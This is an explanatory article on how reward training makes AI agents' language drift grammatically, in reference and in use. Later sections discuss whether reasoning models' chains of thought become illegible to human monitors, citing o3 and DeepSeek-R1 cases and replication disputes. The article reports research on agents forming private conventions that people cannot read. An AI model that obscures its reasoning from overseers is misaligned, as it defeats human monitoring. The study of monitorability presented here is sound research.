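# Syntactic, semantic and pragmatic drift in language-model agents trained by reward

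## What are the three kinds of language drift?

Language drift is the movement of an AI agent's messages away from the human language it started with, during training on a reward. It affects agents that already have a fair command of a human language, such as English, and then go through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and receives a score for the results. If the score depends only on what a message achieves, the message can earn full marks without being good English. Researchers distinguish three kinds of drift. In syntactic drift, the messages become less grammatical. In semantic drift, words come to stand for other things. In pragmatic drift, the sentences may stay fluent and true, but the agent uses them to convey something that a human reader would not take from them.

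Most of what researchers know about the three kinds of drift comes from small experiments between 2019 and 2021, in which pairs of agents translated sentences or guessed pictures. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) has since applied the term at a larger scale, to the reasoning that large language models write before they answer. These models learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), which rewards a model based on a checkable final answer and does not constrain the wording of its reasoning. People read that reasoning to find out what a model is doing, so a change in its language matters in practice.

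In the early experiments, an agent called the speaker has some information that a listener lacks, and writes the listener a message. The listener, which may be another agent or a person, must act on the message, and the reward is a number that depends on how the action turns out.

The usual way to train the speaker is a policy gradient. The speaker is a language model, so at each step it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability and draws one. It writes a whole message this way, the listener acts, and the reward comes back. The training program then adjusts the speaker's weights so that the words of a well-rewarded message become more probable in that situation, and those of a badly rewarded one less so. In REINFORCE, the classic version, the adjustment follows

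$$(R-b)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m_t \mid m_{<t}, x)$$

where $x$ is what the speaker sees, $m_t$ is the word at position $t$ of its message, $m_{<t}$ is the message up to that point, $\theta$ stands for the speaker's weights and $R$ for the reward. The baseline $b$ is an estimate of the usual reward, which many researchers subtract so that only better-than-usual messages gain. One number, $R$, applies to every word of the message alike.

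Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) ran into trouble with this method early. In *Deal or No Deal?*, they trained agents to bargain over books, hats and balls, but updated only one of the two agents because updating both had "led to divergence from human language".

### The translation game

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) designed a game in which two agents translate French into German through English. Agent A reads a French sentence and writes an English one. Agent B reads A's English, without seeing the French, and writes German. Lee and colleagues first trained each agent on its own language pair with text from TED talks, so both could already translate when the game began. The agents then played the game on Multi30k, a collection of 30,000 photographs, each with a caption in English, French and German.

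Agent A's reward is the log probability that Agent B gives to the correct German caption after reading A's message:

$$R = \log p_B(\text{De} \mid \overline{\text{En}})$$

The bar marks English that the agent wrote, rather than the human caption. Agent B learns, by ordinary supervised training, to predict the correct German from whatever A sends. B is a joint listener, meaning that its weights train together with the speaker's, so it can adjust if A's English becomes strange.

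Lee and colleagues use the human English caption only for measurement. The main advantage of this design is that every message between the agents can be compared with a human sentence that has the intended meaning. Negotiation and navigation tasks usually have no such sentence.

The comparison used BLEU, a standard score in machine translation. BLEU measures what share of the words in the machine's output also occur in the human reference, then does the same for runs of two, three and four words. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the output is too short. Researchers normally compute it over a whole test set and report it on a scale from 0 to 100. For example, the human caption for one drifted message was "a child sitting on a rock formation", and the agent wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken". Four of the agent's eight words match; the second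 "sitting" and the second "on" do not, because the caption has only one of each. Two of its seven word pairs match ("sitting on" and "on a"), and none of its three-word runs do.

The game gives two BLEU scores. One compares A's English with the human English caption, and a fall in this score during training measures drift. The other compares B's German with the human German caption and measures success at the task. Before any reward training, the agents scored 27.18 on the English and 16.30 on the German. Both scores are modest, as one would expect of translators trained on talks and tested on photo captions.

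BLEU falls as messages grow longer, because extra words lower the share that matches the reference. Agent A had no incentive to end its messages and tended to repeat the same word, so Lee and colleagues capped each message at the length of its French source. Without the cap, a drop in BLEU might have reflected length alone.

BLEU's other weakness is that it compares surface forms. If the caption has "child", "punk" lowers the score exactly as much as "kid" would. A doubled "on" also lowers the score, though it is an error of grammar and "punk" is an error of meaning. Lee and colleagues give "a pair of elephants and a large feline" as a faithful paraphrase of "2 elephants and 1 lion", but only two of its eight words would match. So a large fall in English BLEU is good evidence that an agent's messages have moved away from what people wrote, but identifying the kind of drift requires looking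 at the messages or using a different measure.

### The picture-guessing game

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses a referential game, in which a speaker describes a target picture and a listener must choose between it and one wrong picture, called the distractor. A random guess therefore succeeds half the time. The pictures come from Abstract Scenes, a set of 10,000 cartoons about two children called Mike and Jenny, each with about six human-written captions. The speaker receives a reward of 1 if the listener picks the right picture and −1 if it picks the wrong one.

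The listener is a simple network that turns the message and each picture into lists of numbers, then picks the picture whose numbers best match the message's, as measured by their dot product. Lazaridou and colleagues tried a joint listener and a fixed listener. They trained the fixed listener beforehand on well-chosen human captions and then froze it, so it could provide rewards but could not adapt.

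Most of the speakers start as a captioning model, a network trained to describe one picture at a time. Such a model produces decent English but has not been trained to play the game. It may well describe the target as "Jenny and Mike are sitting" when they are also sitting in the distractor, so the caption doesn't distinguish the two pictures. The reward is meant to teach the speaker which true details of a picture are worth mentioning.

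To measure how much reward could teach a speaker without changing its language, Lazaridou and colleagues had people play both parts and allowed the speaker to send only existing captions of the target. They used 1,000 easy pairs of pictures and 1,000 hard pairs, in which the target and distractor look alike. When the speaker could not see the distractor and sent a true caption at random, the listener's accuracy was 0.81 on hard pairs and 0.92 on easy ones. When the speaker saw both pictures and chose the caption to fit, accuracy rose to 0.97 and 1.0.

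Each of these conditions had only 50 rounds, so the 0.81 could easily be off by five or six points. A separate test with 400 human judgements gives the figure some support. In that test, an automatic speaker that also drew a true caption at random again scored 0.81 on the hard pairs.

On hard pairs, true English descriptions sent without regard to the distractor fail about one time in five, while the available human captions nearly always include one that would have identified the target. A speaker can therefore earn considerably more reward while still using ordinary English. A trained speaker that scores well below 0.81 with human listeners is less useful to them than one that gives any true description of the target and ignores the distractor.

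### Grammar lost, reference moved, use changed

Syntactic drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. Lazaridou and colleagues fine-tuned one of their captioning models on the game reward alone, and for one picture it produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping". A reader can tell that this caption is ungrammatical without seeing the picture.

Semantic drift is a change in what words or sentences literally refer to, so that a message no longer fits its subject. In the translation game, one of the agents trained on the reward alone wrote "punk" for a child in 15 of the 35 development examples where the human caption had "child". Lee and colleagues note that "punk" never went with "child" in the training data, so the agents must have arrived at the new meaning during the game. The change didn't hurt their performance in the game. For the child on the rock formation, Agent B translated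 the mangled English as "ein kind sitzt auf einem felsen", which matches the human German caption word for word.

That message is also ungrammatical, and in practice the two faults often occur together. The picture game gives a clearer example of a word changing its reference. One of the speakers could only choose among sentences proposed by a frozen captioning model, so its grammar stayed mostly correct. It produced "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" to mean the ground. The sentence is good English, so the fault is only noticeable when the sentence is compared with the picture.

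A message that does not fit its picture is not always a case of drift. The plain captioning model, which had never been trained by reward, wrote "mike is wearing a hat" for the same picture, and Lazaridou and colleagues mark "mike" as wrong. That is an ordinary mistake, made with words in their usual senses. "Punk" is different because it recurs. An agent that writes it for a child in 15 cases out of 35 seems to have given the word a new meaning rather than made a slip. The evidence for "tree" is weaker, because Lazaridou and colleagues report only that the shift happened occasionally and give no count. They define semantic drift by whether a message is adequate to the literal content of the target, so a test based on their definition will count ordinary mistakes as well as changes in meaning.

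Pragmatic drift is a gap between what the speaker uses a message to convey and what a human would take it to convey. It can occur even when the message is fluent and true. In one test round, the speaker's message was "Mike has a hat", but Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a human listener could only guess which was the target. The joint listener, which had trained with the speaker, picked the target. Lazaridou and colleagues attribute this to a private convention, a use of words shared only by training partners.

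Pragmatic drift is named after pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that deals with what people convey beyond the literal content of their words. Someone who hears "Mike has a hat" in a guessing game will reasonably suppose that the speaker mentioned the hat because it tells the pictures apart, and that Mike is bareheaded in the other picture. In the round where Mike wears a hat in both pictures, this inference is wrong, although the sentence is grammatical and matches the target picture. Detecting the problem requires knowing what the distractor shows and how a person would interpret the sentence when looking at both pictures, which makes pragmatic drift by far the hardest of the three kinds to detect by machine.

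### Where the labels came from

Lee and colleagues introduced the split between syntax and semantics as a distinction between two remedies, syntactic and semantic constraints on an agent's messages. They illustrated the difference with the elephants and the lion, using invented messages. Agents under no constraint might send "floopy globber". A syntactic constraint alone would allow "democracy is a political system", which is grammatical English but has nothing to do with elephants. Only a semantic constraint ties the message to its subject. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), published the following year, still included both losses in a single definition, describing agents that slowly lose the syntactic and semantic properties of language as they concentrate on the task.

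Lazaridou and colleagues introduced the three-way division. They credited Lee and colleagues with the existing labels, syntactic and semantic drift, renamed the first "structural drift", and added pragmatic drift as a new type. Brandizzi (2023) gives the same history in a review of the field, *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, and treats structural and semantic drift as the two standard types, with pragmatic drift as a third.

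Usage has since shifted, and "semantic drift" in particular has spread to cover almost any failure to be understood. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, pointed out that historical linguists already used the phrase for changes such as a specific term becoming general, while in machine learning it referred broadly to messages used in ways inconsistent with their natural-language meanings. Their own experiments kept semantic drift separate from syntax. In a strategy game where an instructor sends orders to an executor, they let the instructor choose only among the 500 most frequent well-formed orders in the human data. The instructor could not send an ungrammatical message, so any drift had to be in the meaning.

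They also gave an exact definition for a toy version of the game, where the executor has a red and a blue button and may hear "push red" or "push blue". The probability that the executor presses the button named in the message, $\theta_E$, starts above one half. If training takes it below one half, the executor has undergone semantic drift. Under this definition, the meaning of "push red" can change because the executor responds to it differently, even if the speaker's wording stays the same.

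Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, define semantic drift more broadly, to include any utterance that satisfies the listener but departs from the "semantics and conventions of natural language". The drifted messages they report are mostly strings of vocabulary items with no connection to the coloured shapes the speaker was supposed to describe. By the definitions above, these strings have lost both grammar and reference, so the term "semantic drift" describes only half of what went wrong. Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, use the term for any divergence of language from its source when a speaker and a listener train together. They cite Jacob, Lazaridou and Lu together for the term, although the three groups had defined different things.

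By 2026, "semantic drift" was also being used for problems in agents that were not learning. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term for the distortion that builds up as successive agents summarise and polish a product report until it becomes advertising copy. *Mimosa Framework* (2026) uses it for the tendency of an agent with frozen weights to wander from its original objective during a long task. Both problems are real, but neither is language drift in the sense used here, because the agents' language stays the same throughout and there is no reward to change it.

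Sullivan and Koller take the opposite course and use one term, "language drift", with one quantity behind it. Where $\pi$ is the model and $P^{(HL)}$ is the distribution of human language, they define

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\left(P^{(HL)}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\right)\right]$$

The expectation is over prompts $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence inside it is zero when the model's probabilities for reasoning and answers equal those of human language, and it grows as the model gives less probability to what people would write. Nobody can compute $P^{(HL)}$, but Sullivan and Koller need it only for proofs.

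Sullivan and Koller's definition is clear, but it adds the kinds of drift together without showing how much each contributes to the total divergence. Their opening example comes from a small model trained with RLVR on school arithmetic. The model's reasoning has an odd style, and it also confuses the cost of a dog, which the problem never gives, with the cost of grooming one. Style and reference both count towards the divergence. Sullivan and Koller also exclude cases in which a model repeats a single word to exploit a faulty reward, because they are interested in new but internally coherent ways of using language. Their study would therefore probably exclude "camping camping", which Lazaridou and colleagues count among their clearest cases of structural drift.

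Researchers use these terms loosely, so from here on "language drift" covers all three kinds, but only when the change happens during training on a reward. "Syntactic drift" includes what Lazaridou and colleagues call structural drift. "Semantic drift" means only a change in literal reference. "Pragmatic drift" is the gap between what the speaker uses a message to convey and what a human would take from it. Where researchers have used one of these labels more broadly, the label here depends on what their agents did, and some messages will need two.

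Three checks on drift recur in the literature. A language-model prior is any pressure that keeps messages probable under a model of human text. Perceptual grounding scores a message by how well it fits an image or other perceptual record of its subject. A fixed listener, usually trained on human language, cannot adapt while the speaker trains, so the speaker has to produce messages the listener can already understand.

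## Why does training by reward let an agent's language change?

In all these experiments, the message affects the reward only through what the listener does with it. In the translation game, for example, if Agent B translates "a punk on a rock" and "a child on a rock" into the same German with the same probability, Agent A gets the same reward for both.

For a game in which the listener takes an action, the expected reward is

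$$J=\sum_{x,m,a} p(x)\,p_\theta(m\mid x)\,L(a\mid m)\,R(x,a)$$

where $x$ is what the speaker sees, $m$ is its message, $a$ is the listener's action and $L(a\mid m)$ is the probability of that action after that message. The reward $R$ depends on $x$ and $a$ but not on $m$. Take two messages that lead the listener to the same actions with the same probabilities. Moving probability from one to the other leaves $J$ unchanged, so the reward is indifferent between them, however different they look to a human reader.

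When two messages earn the same reward, the policy-gradient updates in favour of each cancel out on average. But a training run samples only a limited number of messages, so one of the two can become more probable by chance, and nothing in the reward would reverse the change. Chance also affects words that contribute nothing to success, because the same reward $R$ scales the update for every word in the message. When a message with a doubled "on" succeeds, the doubled "on" becomes more probable along with the words that made the message succeed.

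An agent's language is less free to change under supervised training on human captions, because the loss depends on the words themselves. A KL penalty also makes the training objective depend on the wording.

If the listener is fixed, the set of interchangeable messages stays the same throughout training, but a listener trained jointly with the speaker can enlarge the set by learning to respond to a new message as it does to an old one.

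### Two words and two buttons

Jacob and colleagues analyse a toy game that shows this in its simplest form. An instructor sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, then sends "push red" or "push blue" to a second agent, which pushes a button. Both agents earn a reward if the second agent pushes the red button after a triangle or the blue button after a square.

Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and $\theta_E$, as before, the probability that the executor presses the one named. They succeed with probability

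$$S=\theta_I\theta_E+(1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E)$$

The first term is the probability that both agents use the words as English speakers do. The second is the probability that both reverse them, so that the two reversals cancel. Replacing $\theta_I$ with $1-\theta_I$ and $\theta_E$ with $1-\theta_E$ swaps the two terms, so a pair with both values at 0.9 and a pair with both at 0.1 each succeed 82% of the time. In the second pair, the instructor usually sends "push blue" for a triangle and the executor usually responds by pressing red. An English speaker who took over as executor would press the wrong button nine times in ten.

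The swap leaves success unchanged only once both agents have made it. If the instructor is at 0.1 while the executor is still at 0.9, success falls to 18%. Whenever $\theta_E$ passes through one half, success is 50% whatever the instructor does. So two agents that already understand each other would have to get much worse at communicating before they could reverse their words.

Whether training takes them there depends on where they start. Jacob and colleagues study learning in steps so small that it becomes continuous. Up to a constant that only sets the speed, the two values then change according to

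$$\frac{d\theta_I}{dt}=\theta_E-\tfrac12,\qquad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt}=\theta_I-\tfrac12$$

Each agent moves towards the human meanings if its partner's value is above one half, and away from them if it is below. Adding the two equations shows that $\theta_I+\theta_E-1$ grows exponentially and keeps its sign, and subtracting them shows that the difference between the two values shrinks. Both values therefore end at 1 if $\theta_I+\theta_E$ starts above 1, and at 0 if it starts below 1, in which case the executor has undergone semantic drift.

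Suppose the executor starts at 0.7, which means it mostly understands English, and the instructor starts at 0.2, so the sum is 0.9. At first the instructor improves at a rate of 0.2, but the executor gets worse at a rate of 0.3. Eventually the executor learns the wrong meanings from the instructor, so that "push red" means the blue button, and the pair finish with a perfect score.

This result also means that two agents who both start above one half never drift, yet the agents in the translation game drifted even though both could translate before the reward training began. This is probably because a real vocabulary has spare words. In the two-word model, a word can take a new meaning only if the other word gives it up. But "punk" was hardly used in photo captions, so Agent B could learn to translate it as "kind" while still translating "child" correctly, and the pair would not have had to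 go through a period of misunderstanding. The two-word model leaves out this easier route, so its conditions for drift are probably too strict for real language models.

### Several tasks with one executor

Jacob and colleagues then add a second task, in which the triangle calls for the blue button and the square for the red. Each task has its own instructor, but one executor serves both. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the probabilities that the two instructors send "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. The second instructor ought to end up at zero, since its task pays for the opposite pairing. The equations become

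$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dt}=\tfrac12\left(\theta_E-\tfrac12\right),\quad \frac{d\theta_2}{dt}=-\tfrac12\left(\theta_E-\tfrac12\right),\quad \frac{d\theta_E}{dt}=\tfrac12(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

If the two instructors start out identical, the executor does not move at first, because the two tasks push it equally in opposite directions. Meanwhile, if the executor is above one half, the first instructor learns to send "push red" for a triangle and the second learns to send "push blue". As they separate, $\theta_1-\theta_2$ becomes positive and strengthens the meanings the executor already had. An executor that starts at 0.7 with two instructors at 0.2 ends at 1, whereas the executor in the single pair ended at 0. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens for every starting value of $\theta_E$ above one half, however poor the instructors are.

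The combined reward still doesn't favor the original meanings over the reversed ones. It stays the same if each of the three values x is replaced with 1 − x, and an executor that started below one half would settle just as firmly on the reversed meanings. The extra task helps because it makes the executor's starting value determine the outcome, and the executor learned its meanings from people. Training a speaker with several listeners is a related idea. The proof also has narrow assumptions. The instructors start with the same value, and each agent is represented by a single number, which forces the two messages to be opposites.

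Jacob and colleagues tested whether the effect holds in a larger setting, the strategy game MiniRTS. They first trained both agents to imitate people in 5,392 recorded games, then rewarded them with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. For the multitask version, they changed how much damage each type of unit does to the others, which changes the best strategy. Each of three such rule sets had its own instructor, and all three instructors directed the same executor.

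They then collected orders to build a particular unit and recorded which unit the executor built. The probabilities of building a different unit from the one named, added up across all types of unit, came to 2.98 after joint training on one rule set and 1.98 after multitask training. (The total can exceed 1 because it covers several types of unit.) Multitask training cut the mismatches by about a third, whereas it fixed the problem completely in the toy game. Jacob and colleagues give totals only for these two executors, so we don't know how many of the mismatches were already there after imitation.

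They also paired each executor with an instructor that had only imitated people. On the original rules, the multitask executor won 60.7% of games with this unfamiliar partner, and the jointly trained one won 48.4%. The multitask executor was also better with its own instructor, winning 76.5% of games against 65.7%, so changing partners lowered the two win rates by similar amounts, 15.8 and 17.3 points. Some of that loss must come from the imitator being a weaker strategist, so the table of orders and units is better evidence about drift.

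Reward can favour a change of meaning rather than merely allow it. In the strategy game, spearmen are slightly stronger overall than swordsmen, so an executor that builds spearmen when told to build swordsmen will tend to win slightly more often. The meaning of "swordman" (the game's spelling) shifted more than the meanings of the other unit names, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that this advantage is the reason.

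### Three theorems about language models

Sullivan and Koller, in October 2026, extended the indifference argument to large language models. They compare RLVR with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples, including the reasoning. For a prompt $x$, the model writes reasoning $z$ and then an answer $y$. The expected reward in RLVR is the probability of the correct answer,

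$$\mathcal{R}(D,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_z \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\pi(z\mid x)\right]$$

where $D$ supplies the questions and their answers. The sum runs over every possible piece of reasoning, readable or not, and each counts only for the answers it leads to.

They model an RLVR run as any sequence of versions of a model in which expected reward never falls. An SFT run is any sequence in which the model never gets worse at predicting its training examples, as measured by cross-entropy. Language drift, $\mathrm{LD}(\pi)$, is the expected KL divergence from human language to the model, as defined earlier. The first theorem states that drift under RLVR has no upper limit:

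$$\sup_{\text{RLVR runs}}\mathrm{LD}(\pi_n)=\infty$$

The proof constructs a model that always writes the reasoning that is least likely in human language and then gives the correct answer. Mixing more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, but it makes the drift grow without bound. The two-button agents can reverse their words for the same reason.

The second theorem gives a ceiling for SFT. For any choice of training data and starting model, there is a finite number $\gamma$ such that

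$$\sup_{\text{SFT runs}}\mathrm{LD}(\pi_n)\leq\gamma$$

The training data are a fixed distance from human language, and SFT keeps the model within a limited distance of the data, which also limits how far the model can move from human language. That limit could still be very large if the data are strange or the starting model fits them badly.

Both theorems are about what can happen. A sequence counts as an RLVR run even if it jumps from an ordinary model to one that writes gibberish, which no real training program would do. Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR allows drift but does not itself cause it, and that a particular SFT run may well drift further than a particular RLVR run. They also cite a proposal by Shenfeld and colleagues, known as RL's Razor, that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, which would work against drift.

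The third theorem makes a stronger claim. Let $\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)$ be all the models whose drift is at most $\epsilon$. For every $\epsilon\geq 0$ there is some $\delta>\epsilon$ for which

$$\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{B}(\delta)}\mathcal{R}(D,\pi)>\max_{\pi\in\mathcal{B}(\epsilon)}\mathcal{R}(D,\pi)$$

Loosening any limit on drift allows a higher reward. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers cannot both prevent drift and maximise reward, and that more capable models will have to drift further.

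### Does a better model have to write stranger reasoning?

The proof of the third theorem relies on the fact that people sometimes give wrong answers. The best possible model gives the right answer with certainty, so it gives every wrong answer a probability of zero. The KL divergence is infinite whenever the model gives zero probability to something people might write, so the best model has infinite drift. Any model that falls short of it can get more reward by moving closer to it.

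None of this requires the reasoning to change. Suppose that people who try a certain problem get it right nine times in ten, whatever reasoning they write down, and that there is only one wrong answer. A model copies their reasoning exactly, with the same probabilities, but gives the wrong answer with probability $q$. Its drift on this problem is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{1-q}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{q}$$

At $q=0.1$ the model behaves just like the people, and the drift is zero. The drift is 0.14 at 99% accuracy and 0.37 at 99.9%. Each further tenfold cut in errors adds about 0.23, so the drift grows without limit even though the wording of the reasoning stays the same. The theorem is correct, but it does not show that reasoning must become unreadable for reward to rise.

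Under Sullivan and Koller's definition, a model that always reasoned through a problem with the same clear textbook solution would also have infinite drift, because it would never write any of the other solutions people use. The measure counts a loss of variety as drift, even when every sentence is ordinary English.

They anticipate part of this objection. They accept that the divergence in the third theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that language has still drifted if the same reasoning is now followed by different answers. Their example is a task that people usually fail, where human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers. If a model kept that reasoning but answered correctly, it would be writing bad arguments followed by good answers, so the arguments would no longer mean what they used to.

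That would be a serious problem for anyone reading the reasoning to find out what a model is doing. But the model could instead write good arguments that few people would think of. Suppose one person in a hundred solves a problem, with a clear argument in plain English. A model that writes this argument 99 times in 100, and otherwise writes what the other people write, has a drift of about 4.5. This is far more than in the first example, yet a reader could follow all of it. Solving hard problems requires unusual reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller's measure does not distinguish unusual reasoning from unusual language.

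How much reward a developer would have to give up in practice is an empirical question. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that they do not know how steeply the achievable reward rises with drift, and they have not yet tested their third theorem experimentally. They point to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers reported that pressure towards a single language made its reasoning more readable but somewhat lowered its performance. However, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a study of small models in which a reward for accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and a reward for consistency restored it without lowering accuracy. Staying in one language is only a small part of being readable, but these results suggest that the loss in performance varies from case to case and is sometimes zero.

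### An experiment with school arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller suspect that drift arises mainly when a model has to learn something new. If the model can already solve a task, RLVR mostly makes its existing behaviour more reliable. If it can't, it has to find new ways of reasoning, which may also change how it writes.

They tested this on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems with worked solutions. They used three base models, which had been trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants. Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained each model five times by SFT and five times by RLVR, with a different random seed each time, for a total of 30 runs. For RLVR they used a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that samples many answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

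They measured how well other models could follow the reasoning, as a stand-in for drift. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through, and showed each fragment, without the question, to three small assistant models, which had to guess the writer's answer. A guess counted if it matched that answer, whether or not the answer was correct. The design draws in part on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026).

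For each model, Sullivan and Koller subtracted the SFT score from the RLVR score at every cut-off point and took the area under the resulting curve. A negative area means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow. They repeated the test with the other four runs of the same model and training method as readers, to see whether models with the same training could follow one another's reasoning.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
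|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy after SFT | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| Legibility to assistant models, RLVR minus SFT | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Legibility to sibling runs, RLVR minus SFT | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |

RLVR made the reasoning of Llama and Gemma harder to follow than SFT did, but made almost no difference to Qwen's. Because the two methods produced models that differed in accuracy, Sullivan and Koller also compared versions with about the same accuracy. The areas hardly changed in this comparison, at −0.28, −0.18 and 0.01.

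Qwen was also the model with the least to learn. Before training, it solved about 61% of the problems at some point in its output, but it often went on to invent and answer further questions, and only the last answer counted. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma started at 8% and 3% by the same measure, so they had to acquire most of their ability during training. The pattern fits the hypothesis, but it rests on three models, only one of which had little to learn, and that model, Qwen, is also larger than the other two. A better test would train the same model on one task it can nearly do and another it can't.

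The legibility score also depends on more than language. The test cuts reasoning by length, so a wordy solution that reaches its main calculation late will score worse than a brief one, even if both are clear. The RLVR models tended to be wordy. One wrote that the shoes for a man's three children were "2 pairs of shoes for each of his 3 children", where the SFT model multiplied two by three. The SFT models also learned from GSM8K's own solutions, and the assistant models' training data may well have included that style.

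Sullivan and Koller take the result for sibling runs to show that each RLVR run of Llama and Gemma drifted in its own direction. But the SFT runs had all imitated the same worked solutions, so one would expect them to read one another's text easily. With no shared text to imitate, the RLVR runs could have scored lower because they ended up with different styles, even if each style was quite ordinary.

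Some examples do look like changes of meaning. One RLVR model had to find two fewer than 25 and wrote "2 - 25 = 23", which gives the right answer but has the subtraction the wrong way round. Another stated that three cities had 240 sheep in total, then added one city's 20 sheep again to get the correct 260. Sullivan and Koller present these as anecdotes, and without counts, as with "tree" in the picture game, they might be ordinary slips. Sullivan and Koller did check that the models relied on their reasoning. When it was replaced with reasoning of similar length from a different problem, the models became much less likely to give their original answers.

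The experiment shows only that, on one dataset, RLVR left the reasoning of two small models harder for other small models to follow than SFT did. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that this reasoning is still far easier to read than some reasoning from larger models. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) provides some independent support. In its experiments, ordinary GRPO moved a model's word choice further from that of a weaker, frozen model than did a method in which the frozen model wrote parts of the output during training.

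Larger models don't necessarily follow the same course. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade several leading models' reasoning on difficult benchmarks for whether a person could follow it and whether it contained everything needed to reach the answer. The models did well on both. This suggests that reward training doesn't always make reasoning unreadable, since these models should have been among the worst affected if it did.

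### Do unreadable passages do useful work?

Sullivan and Koller cite Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) as evidence that a model may use unreadable reasoning to think in a way that people can't follow, rather than producing it as a harmless by-product of training. By their account, Jose found nonsensical passages in the reasoning of leading models, and removing them made performance considerably worse. They infer that the text was legible to the model even though people could not read it.

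Part of that evidence has since failed to replicate. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated Jose's experiment on DeepSeek-R1 with the same code but a different company's servers. The experiment put 100 graduate-level science questions to the model three times each, and GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to read. Jose's responses had an average illegibility of 4.3, and about a fifth scored 7 or more. The new run averaged 2.3, and no response scored above 5. Nostalgebraist concluded that the company running the model for Jose had probably set it up badly, which can make R1 produce strings of random words. Any illegibility caused by that setup would not be language drift, because it did not result from training.

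The scores on the questions also suggest that the original servers were faulty. Of the 60 most illegible responses in Jose's data, 42 were wrong. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least readable on average, 78% of answers from the original servers were wrong, compared with 48% from the new ones. In a comment on the post, Jose called the argument "pretty convincing" and accepted that faulty servers had contaminated his results.

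He kept part of the idea. He pointed out that unreadable reasoning might help a model compared with no reasoning at all, even if readable reasoning would help it more. He also thought that his other results, in which models still seemed to get some use out of illegible text, might still hold. Nostalgebraist agreed that the new run hadn't tested this. The run shows that R1 does better when its reasoning is readable, but not what would happen if one deleted the gibberish and left everything else in place.

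Deletion tests are also hard to interpret. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) examines the hypothesis that a model reading a finished chain of reasoning takes its answer mainly from wherever the chain states one, and makes little use of the steps before it. If so, deleting a passage that happens to state the answer will hurt performance even if the rest of the passage had no effect. Much readable reasoning also seems to have very little effect. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a 2025 study of open models in which between 30% and 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers. To show that unreadable passages matter, a researcher would therefore need to compare the effect of removing them with that of removing readable passages of the same length.

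It is also hard to agree on what counts as unreadable. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports that the behaviour was difficult to reproduce in open models and that using a language model as the judge has limitations. Some strange-looking text is human in origin. *The Unintelligibility is Ours*, a forum post about DeepSeek V3.2, examines the model's habit of shortening words on long problems, such as writing "Dg" for "dog". The post concludes that the model is imitating people's hurried notes, rather than starting to develop a more compact private language in response to DeepSeek's penalty on long reasoning. The abbreviations save no tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes: "dog" is one token, while "Dg" is two. One passage of shorthand used 92 tokens, compared with 89 when the words were written out. The model also makes Chinese spelling mistakes typical of people typing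 quickly on a phonetic keyboard.

OpenAI's models are the hardest to explain in this way. The reasoning of its o3 model contains runs such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and a faulty third-party server is an unlikely cause because examples also come from OpenAI's own research. In the discussion below the post, a co-author of a study of these transcripts argues that rewarding correct answers changes the meanings of words unless developers intervene. Others reply that o3 is an exception and that models from many other companies write much more ordinary English. Neither side can settle this, because outsiders rarely know what other pressure a company has put on its models' reasoning. The co-author reports that o3 already used words with new meanings before its safety training, which included supervised training on its reasoning, but that its worst repetitions appeared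 mainly afterwards.

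## What does a language-model prior catch, and what does it miss?

A reward based only on results is the same for two messages that have the same effect on the listener. A language-model prior breaks the tie by giving some weight to the wording. Researchers have built such priors in several ways, which differ mainly in whether the model of human language has access to what the message is about.

The simplest version is a likelihood reward. For the translation game, Lee and colleagues trained a separate language model on English text and added its score to Agent A's reward:

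$$R=\log p_B(\text{De}\mid\overline{\text{En}})+\beta\log p_{LM}(\overline{\text{En}})$$

The first term is the original reward, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the second. The language model receives only the English message, so its score depends on how ordinary the English is, not on whether it correctly translates the French sentence.

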